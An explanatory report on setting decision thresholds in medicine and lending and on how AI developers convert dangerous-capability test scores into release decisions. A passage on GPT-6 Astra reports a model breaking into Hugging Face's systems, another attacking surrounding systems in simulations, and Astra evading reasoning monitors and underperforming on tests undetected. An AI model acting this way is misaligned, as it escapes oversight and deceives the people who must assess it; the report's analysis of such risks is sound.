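# Setting action thresholds on continuous risk estimates for AI deployment decisions

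## Risk scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

An action threshold is the value of a score or estimate at which a decision changes. A laboratory measures the blood in a stool sample, and the health service offers a colonoscopy if the concentration is above a set level. A bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default and refuses the loan if that chance is above a set level. In both cases, a continuous number is used to make a yes-or-no decision. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have faced a similar problem. They test a model for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and use the results to help decide whether and how to release it. Medicine, lending, drug-safety monitoring and environmental regulation have long experience with thresholds. How much of that experience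 applies to AI depends first on what kind of number the threshold is applied to.

### Ranking and calibration

Some scores only rank cases by risk. A stool sample with 100 micrograms of blood per gram is more worrying than one with 50, but neither number is a probability of having cancer, and the first does not necessarily mean twice the risk of the second. Other scores are risk estimates, meaning probabilities that a harm will occur. These estimates are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% turn out to have the disease.

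Statisticians usually measure ranking by the AUC, the area under a curve described below. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on order, halving every probability would leave it unchanged but would change decisions considerably. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two formulas for ten-year cardiovascular risk against the records of 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional cutoff of 20%, QRISK2 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham selects 206 because its "20%" corresponds to a lower rate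 of actual disease.

Newer models can have the same problem. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models that estimate the chance of a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Their AUCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84, yet one model overestimated the risk over part of the range and another underestimated it.

Checking calibration requires data on many outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. They also warn that a formula from a hospital where a disease is common may overestimate risk in one where it is rarer. An uncalibrated score can still have a sensible threshold if someone tracks the outcomes of cases above and below it. For example, a bowel screening programme doesn't need to know the probability of cancer at each concentration of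 blood in the stool, because colonoscopies show how many of the people above the cutoff had cancer.

### Moving the cutoff

Here, "positive" means "judged dangerous". A false positive is a safe case treated as dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous case treated as safe. These terms can be confusing with AI, because a model that does well on a test of dangerous abilities is a positive, even though in everyday speech it has passed.

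Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that score above the cutoff, and specificity is the share of safe cases that score below it. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

Suppose 1,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous, and a score from 0 to 100. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general.

| | Cutoff at 70 | Cutoff at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged (true positives) | 60 | 90 |
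| Dangerous, missed (false negatives) | 40 | 10 |
| Safe, flagged (false positives) | 45 | 180 |
| Safe, cleared (true negatives) | 855 | 720 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 57% | 33% |

Lowering the cutoff catches 30 more dangerous cases but adds 135 false alarms, or 4.5 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't show. Reducing both errors at once would require a better test.

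*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, shows the same trade-off in the exercise electrocardiogram, where doctors look for a dip in part of the heart's electrical trace. Counting only dips of 2.5 millimetres or more as abnormal raises very few false alarms but misses most patients with coronary disease. A cutoff of 1 millimetre catches about 70% of patients with the disease and wrongly flags about 15% of people without it. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUC.

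Now keep the invented test as it was and let only 20 of the 1,000 cases be dangerous. The cutoff at 70 flags 12 of them along with 49 safe cases, so 20% of alarms are true, down from 57%. The cutoff at 50 flags 18 dangerous cases and 196 safe ones, and the share of true alarms falls to 8%. Bayes' theorem gives the general relation, with $b$ for the base rate:

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{b \times \text{sensitivity}}{b \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-b)\times(1-\text{specificity})}$$

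At the cutoff of 70, a dangerous case is 12 times as likely as a safe one to set off the alarm (60% against 5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 12. If the odds were 1 to 9 before the alarm, they become 12 to 9, and the case is more likely dangerous than not. If they were 1 to 49, they become 12 to 49, and the alarm is probably false. When severe danger is rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms, and people who learn to ignore those will also ignore the true ones.

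The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that they may not, since a test can be worse at finding early disease, the kind found in populations where few people are ill. The two figures are also not always well known. Across 13 studies of CT scans for detecting whether lung cancer had spread within the chest, sensitivity ranged from 29% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 2% to 54%.

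In January 2026 NHS England (2026) announced that it would lower the blood level that triggers further investigation in bowel screening from 120 micrograms per gram to 80, and that it would offer 35% more screening colonoscopies each year as a result. About 2 in 100 participants had needed further tests, and Pharmacy Business' *NHS to lower threshold for bowel cancer screening* reports that this may rise to 3. Bowel Cancer UK's *NHS to increase sensitivity of bowel cancer screening in England* (2026) reports that the programme should find around 600 more cancers early each year, an increase of about 11%, and 2,000 more people with high-risk polyps. On these estimates, the added colonoscopies will find cancer roughly a third as often as the existing ones, as one would expect, since the newly referred people have less blood in their samples.

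### Four fields that work with thresholds

The person who measures a risk often does not decide how much of it to accept. In the English case, the UK National Screening Committee, an advisory body, recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, and the screening programme implemented the lower threshold eight years later, as the committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) records. The other fields divide the work differently and differ in how quickly anyone finds out that a decision was wrong.

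| Field | What is estimated | Action triggered | Who sets the threshold | How soon errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (bowel screening) | Presence of cancer, from blood in a stool sample | Colonoscopy | Advisory committee and health service | False positives at the colonoscopy; false negatives when symptoms appear or at a later screen |
| Lending | Chance that a borrower defaults | Refusal or a higher interest rate | The lender, within the law | False negatives within months or years; false positives seldom, since a refused applicant never gets to repay |
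| Drug-safety monitoring | Whether a drug causes a harm, from reports of side effects | Investigation, then perhaps a warning or withdrawal | Regulators and manufacturers | Months to years, as reports and studies accumulate |
| Environmental regulation | Added risk of disease from an exposure | Emission limit or clean-up | Regulators and legislatures | Often decades, and rarely for an identifiable person |

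The last column matters most for the comparison with AI. A lender that sets its cutoff too loosely sees the losses in its accounts and can tighten the cutoff, but a regulator that misjudges a slow carcinogen may not learn of the mistake in time to correct it.

### Capability tests and the thresholds that AI developers use

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early case for such testing, pointed out that developers could unintentionally train a general-purpose model with skills in deception, cyberattack or weapons design. Testers cannot reproduce the harm, so they use proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of checking whether a model helps a person pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen,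 as a proxy for whether it could help an amateur build a bioweapon. The result is typically a graded score, such as the share of questions answered correctly.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking such results to safeguards and release decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the provisions in these frameworks as if-then commitments. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer adds security measures, deployment restrictions and live monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

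The condition that triggers an action can be set on different quantities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds on compute, capability and risk.

A compute threshold is set on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares this figure with the 10<sup>26</sup> in a since-revoked US executive order. Compute is easy to measure, and so far models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers it at best a first filter for models that may need a closer look (*Thresholds for Frontier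 AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

A capability threshold is a described level of ability that triggers safeguards or restrictions. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR examined contain one. A risk threshold states the limit directly, as the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from US aviation guidance, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI safety frameworks typically have no explicit number of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons: there is little historical data, the failures may be of new kinds, and the interaction between an AI system and society is hard to model. Koessler and colleagues also regard capabilities as easier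 to evaluate than risk, which is much of the appeal of basing decisions on capabilities.

A capability score is convenient, but it is not a probability of harm, because harm also depends on other conditions. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, modeled these conditions for criminal groups attacking a large company. Their model multiplies the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chances of success at three successive stages, and the damage per successful attack. A test of hacking skill is relevant to only some of these terms.

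For one stage, creating and deploying malware, cybersecurity experts turned a score into a probability. They were told the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and estimated the attackers' chance of success with that model's help. The estimates rose from a baseline of 25% without AI to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model able to solve the hardest challenges. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The estimates also apply only if the attackers can access the model's abilities. Two models with identical scores can therefore carry different risks if one has strong safeguards and anyone can download the other. The same model may also add little for a novice who lacks a laboratory and a lot for an organisation that has one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from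 the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this with a ladder whose lower rungs some actors already own.

Language models do very well on biology benchmarks, in places better than experts, but those scores could not have predicted how often novices using the models would complete a set of laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned either to have access to leading AI models, with safety classifiers switched off, or to have only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, against 5 of the 76 without. With so few successes, the effect of AI remains uncertain. The interval for the ratio of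 the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and participants with AI did tend to get further through the individual steps. The models of late 2026 are also much stronger than those tested.

Medical researchers can calibrate a risk score by collecting outcomes from many thousands of similar people until the frequencies are known. AI developers have very few outcomes to collect, because each developer releases only a few models a year, each model is unlike the last, and the severe harms in question have mostly not happened. No one can count how many truly dangerous models a test has caught or missed, so its sensitivity and specificity in the strict sense are unknown, and so is the base rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore relies instead on structured expert judgement, as nuclear-power regulators have done. Its risk models often have tens of parameters,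 and experts estimate each one at five levels of AI capability.

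## How AI developers turn test results into release decisions

AI developers lack the kind of outcome data that screening programmes have, so they use written procedures and considerable expert judgement to turn test scores into release decisions. This section compares the procedures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the owner of Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still at version 2, but the company is rewriting it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

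### From threat scenario to release

OpenAI's handling of biological weapons illustrates the usual steps. The company first describes a threat scenario. It sets thresholds only for dangers it considers plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In one qualifying scenario, a novice with a basic technical background makes a known pathogen with a model's help. OpenAI then bases the capability threshold on that scenario, rating a model "High" in biology if it gives such novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could.

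OpenAI then looks for something it can test. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company names laboratory skill as one of the main obstacles for novices, especially practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. Four sets of questions test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. For each set, OpenAI has an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had these results:

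| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% (80th-percentile expert) | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge (60 questions) | 80% (most common expert answer) | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36% (80th-percentile expert) | 48% | 63% |

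The last column counts refusals as correct answers, because a model that refuses dangerous questions looks less capable than it is. This gives an upper bound, and in the third test it moves Astra from below the threshold to above it.

Astra therefore exceeded three of the four thresholds. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests no longer distinguish well between strong models, and it has no formula for combining the four results. It treated Astra "precautionarily" as High and said that studies of people doing real laboratory work might change this conclusion. The caution makes sense because the tests compare a model with experts answering questions, while the capability threshold is about novices doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues examined this gap in their trial.

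OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how the planned release could lead to harm, which safeguards block each route to that harm, and how well those safeguards work. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

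OpenAI can still release a model that crosses the High threshold once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development and commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. Google similarly considers a model acceptable if it is below every threshold or if the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It also regards small, private deployments as less risky than public ones. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and gave only limited access to it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

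Crossing a capability threshold thus leads to safeguards, somewhat as a positive result in bowel screening leads to a colonoscopy. But a colonoscopy also shows whether the positive result was correct, and adding safeguards doesn't provide that check. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to enable one.

### Three thresholds and how far they can be measured

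One of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical ability in cybersecurity is that a model can produce, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences. This is the most measurable of the three thresholds discussed here, because testers can run an exploit and see whether it works. But OpenAI does not define how many systems are "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

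Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns uplift, the extra help a model gives an attacker. A model reaches it if, in Google's reference scenarios, it helps people with modest resources enough to add severely to the expected harm. The baseline is a world without generative AI. Testers can measure uplift in a controlled trial, at least for parts of a task, but expected harm also depends on factors that no test of the model measures, such as how many people would try to cause it. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

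A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate (two years of progress in one), automation is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be $9^2 = 81$ times.

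That arithmetic is clear, but no one can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. In July 2026, Anthropic considered a case in which progress stays constant but would have slowed dramatically without AI tools. It decided that this case would not cross the threshold, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The three policies also differ in what happens around the threshold:

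| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | No fixed scores; staff weigh all the evidence | Indicative thresholds on automated tests | Alert thresholds, from scores, expert opinion or both |
| Condition for release above a threshold | A reasoned case that the benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Remaining risk at an acceptable level |
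| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | "Appropriate governance function" |
| If a rival's model is as dangerous | Board and trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on this | May relax safeguards, but must stay stricter than the rival | May count as a reason that its own release adds little risk |

Google's alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off the alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may reset the alert. This is sensible when the test turns out to be too easy, but it also means the alert score does not bind the company.

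The last row of the table concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to what is already available. OpenAI would relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would also have to announce the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors.

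### What Anthropic replaced in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". This commitment implied a pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready.

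In October 2024, Anthropic had already dropped two numerical rules from its 2023 policy. One was a sixfold buffer, meant to ensure that testing would catch a model well before further scaling took it over a threshold. The other reserved 1% of computing power for elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also records in its log of policy changes that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

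Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It states that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the world might become less safe.

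Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better for current models. For future models, it has replaced the lists of controls with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make. At the lower biological and chemical threshold, for example, a developer should argue strongly that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe.

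Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the evidence on each model's abilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. A new model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed requires a separate analysis. A report must have outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted information that matters for judging the risk.

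The commitment to delay is now much narrower and applies only to models above that same research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. If some competitors are close behind and careless, which is more likely, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

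The change makes review harder for outsiders. They could check a list of controls item by item, but they have to judge the quality of an argument, and Anthropic warns that developers may differ widely on what makes a good one. On the other hand, a list written years in advance may include the wrong controls, and a risk report has to address whether the safeguards work.

### Three decisions

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that its newest model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model, and it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In one trial described in the model's system card, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological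 weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial assessed the written plans, not whether participants could produce a working weapon.

The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had decided that ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that people were more likely to get such access by bypassing the safeguards than by stealing the model.

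On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites internal tests from the preceding few days and expert assessments, but gives no scores. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. It restricted network access, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal uses of the model that did not yet meet the stricter security rules.

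OpenAI was already dealing with an accident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

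These measures fell short of a complete halt, because some training continued under stricter controls. They also had two causes, a capability threshold and the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI dates the two-week pause from the incident. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what a capability threshold can achieve by itself.

**GPT-6 Astra, September 2026.** On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra's most striking score was 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in the component that runs JavaScript in web browsers. OpenAI warns that Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training, which makes this score the least reliable. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled.

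OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 software targets, while Sol broke through 1.

Tests on real products matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

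Results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. A narrow reading of "many hardened" systems could have kept Astra below Critical, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

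OpenAI released Astra two days later. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulations modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both results are for the models without the additional classifiers and monitors that OpenAI runs in production. The company also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

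One of these layers monitors the reasoning that Astra writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to, and that it could also deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI still judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, but gave no probability for the remaining risk.

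OpenAI also released Astra before updating its written policy. In 2025 the company had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. In September 2026 it classified Astra under the 2025 definitions and used blog posts and the system card to describe the safeguards it considered sufficient.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

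In two of these decisions, the developer acted without having established that the model was dangerous. Let $p$ be the probability, given the evidence, that a model is above a capability threshold. A developer that waits for proof adds safeguards only when $p$ is close to 1, while one that follows the rule "cannot rule out" adds them unless $p$ is below some small value $\varepsilon$. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is ambiguous. No developer discussed here has published a value for $\varepsilon$, so applying the rule depends on when the developer's experts consider it ruled out that the model is above the threshold.

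Anthropic had begun to shift the burden of proof before Opus 4, requiring from October 2024 an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Google has since included this idea in the definition of one of its thresholds. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness if, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

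The rule reduces false negatives but produces more false positives. A false positive does less harm when the response is to add safeguards than when it is to cancel a release, but it still does some. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work.

The rule also becomes less informative as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but found that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it judged that the threshold had not been crossed. If developers can no longer rule out danger for any new model, the test results no longer distinguish one release from another, and the decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough.

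Google requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, for models that reach a critical level. The company that makes the argument also decides whether it is adequate. Anthropic considers this unsatisfactory in the long run and recommends that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

### What the law requires

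The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to prescribing thresholds. It is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. They choose the tiers and acceptance criteria themselves.

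California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. They must also follow the framework, so the thresholds they set voluntarily become binding, but they may change it if they publish the new version and their reasons. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sets its thresholds for far greater harms. Anthropic deals with the legal definition in a separate compliance document.

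New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three states sets a test score or a probability of harm above which a developer may not release a model.

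## Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

A legislature would need a way to choose such a number before putting it into law. Doctors have had a method since 1975, when the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Their threshold depends only on the harm each kind of error does. Lenders can derive the same formula from profits and losses.

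### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor can either treat a patient or leave them untreated, and has no further test to offer. The patient is sick with probability $p$. The doctor gives each of the four possible outcomes a value, called a utility. These values are invented:

| | Patient is sick | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 85 | 95 |
| Leave untreated | 40 | 100 |

Treatment gains a sick patient 45 points (85 minus 40), which is its net benefit, $B$. It costs a healthy patient 5 points (100 minus 95), perhaps through side effects, and this is its net harm, $H$. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the threshold by comparing the average value of the two choices. Treatment is better when

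$$p\,U_{\text{treat, sick}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{treat, healthy}} > p\,U_{\text{leave, sick}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{leave, healthy}}$$

Moving the terms for sick patients to the left and those for healthy patients to the right gives

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,H, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

With the values in the table, the threshold is 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. At exactly 10%, both choices have an average value of 94.

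A false negative costs the patient $B$, the benefit of a treatment they needed, and a false positive costs them $H$. The loss ratio, $L$, is therefore $B/H$, and the threshold is $1/(1+L)$:

| Loss ratio | Treat if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Only the ratio matters, so a doctor just has to judge how many times worse one error is than the other, without putting a number on each outcome. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

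The formula also shows when to act on an alarm that is probably false. In the earlier hypothetical test, only about 20% of the alarms for a rare danger were true. But with a loss ratio of 9, the threshold is 10%, so acting on such an alarm is still the better choice.

### When another test is available

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaced the single threshold with two, because doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, testing is worthwhile. Above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

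Let $Se$ be the test's sensitivity, $Sp$ its specificity and $T$ its own cost or harm, measured on the same scale as $B$ and $H$. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas that, in this notation, are

$$p_{\text{lower}} = \frac{(1-Sp)H + T}{(1-Sp)H + Se\,B} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{Sp\,H - T}{Sp\,H + (1-Se)B}$$

For the same patient, $H = 5$ and $B = 45$. If a test has 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity and a burden of half a point, the lower threshold is 1.5/41.5, or 3.6%, and the upper threshold is 3.5/8.5, or 41%.

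The test is rarely justified when the probability of disease is outside this range. At 2%, a positive result raises the probability only to about 8%, still below the 10% needed for treatment. At 50%, a negative result lowers it to 11%, so the doctor should treat anyway. A more burdensome test narrows the range from both sides. Once the burden reaches 3.15 points, the two thresholds meet at 10% and the test is never worth doing.

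*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* applies this to children with fever in places where malaria is common. Without a test, fever alone justifies treatment, because untreated malaria can be fatal and the drugs are reasonably cheap. When a rapid test becomes available, clinicians must first ask whether its result could change what they do. If a child's probability of malaria is above the upper threshold, the test adds cost without changing the treatment.

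### The break-even rule in lending

A loan earns the lender 5 if the borrower repays and loses 45 if the borrower defaults. At a default probability of $p$, the expected profit is

$$5(1-p) - 45p = 5 - 50p$$

The expected profit is zero at $p = 10\%$. A lender forgoes 5 by refusing a good borrower and loses 45 by accepting a bad one, so the loss ratio is 9, as in the medical example.

If 100 borrowers each have an 8% chance of default, the lender can expect 92 repayments worth 460 and 8 defaults costing 360, a profit of 100. At 12% it can expect to lose 100. The 10% cutoff applies to the riskiest borrower worth accepting, and a lender whose borrowers default at an *average* rate of 10% makes no profit. The cutoff also depends on the contract. If a higher interest rate raises the gain from 5 to 8, the lender can accept a default probability of up to 8/53, or about 15%, provided the higher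 payments don't cause more defaults.

A bank's cutoff also depends on the cost of holding capital, which the international Basel rules require as protection against possible losses. If that capital costs 1 per loan, a repaid loan earns 4, a default loses 46, and the break-even probability of default falls to 8%. *How Basel will affect Optimal Cut-offs* (Oliver and Thomas, 2017) argues that banks need to adjust their cutoffs for this reason.

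Capital rules can also lead to riskier lending. *Regulatory Capital Decisions in the context of Consumer Loan Portfolios* analyses managers who want more market share than they can reach with a single cutoff, for instance because they have run out of capital. They can gain it only by lending to applicants who are riskier than is optimal, which makes the portfolio riskier without increasing the capital that the rules require.

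Limited capacity makes a cutoff stricter. Suppose a lender has money for 600 loans, and the 600th safest applicant has a default probability of 6%. The lender should stop there, even though loans at 7% would be profitable, because each of those would displace a safer one. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that can perform a limited number of colonoscopies.

The effect of competition is harder to predict because it could make lenders either more or less cautious. If a rival forces the lender to cut its interest rate, so that a repaid loan earns 3 instead of 5, the break-even probability falls to 3/48, or about 6%, and the lender should be more cautious. But in the Federal Reserve's October 2025 survey of loan officers, banks that had eased their standards for business loans commonly cited more aggressive competition as a reason. A bank may accept a poor loan to keep a customer or market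 share, and the formula doesn't include the value of either.

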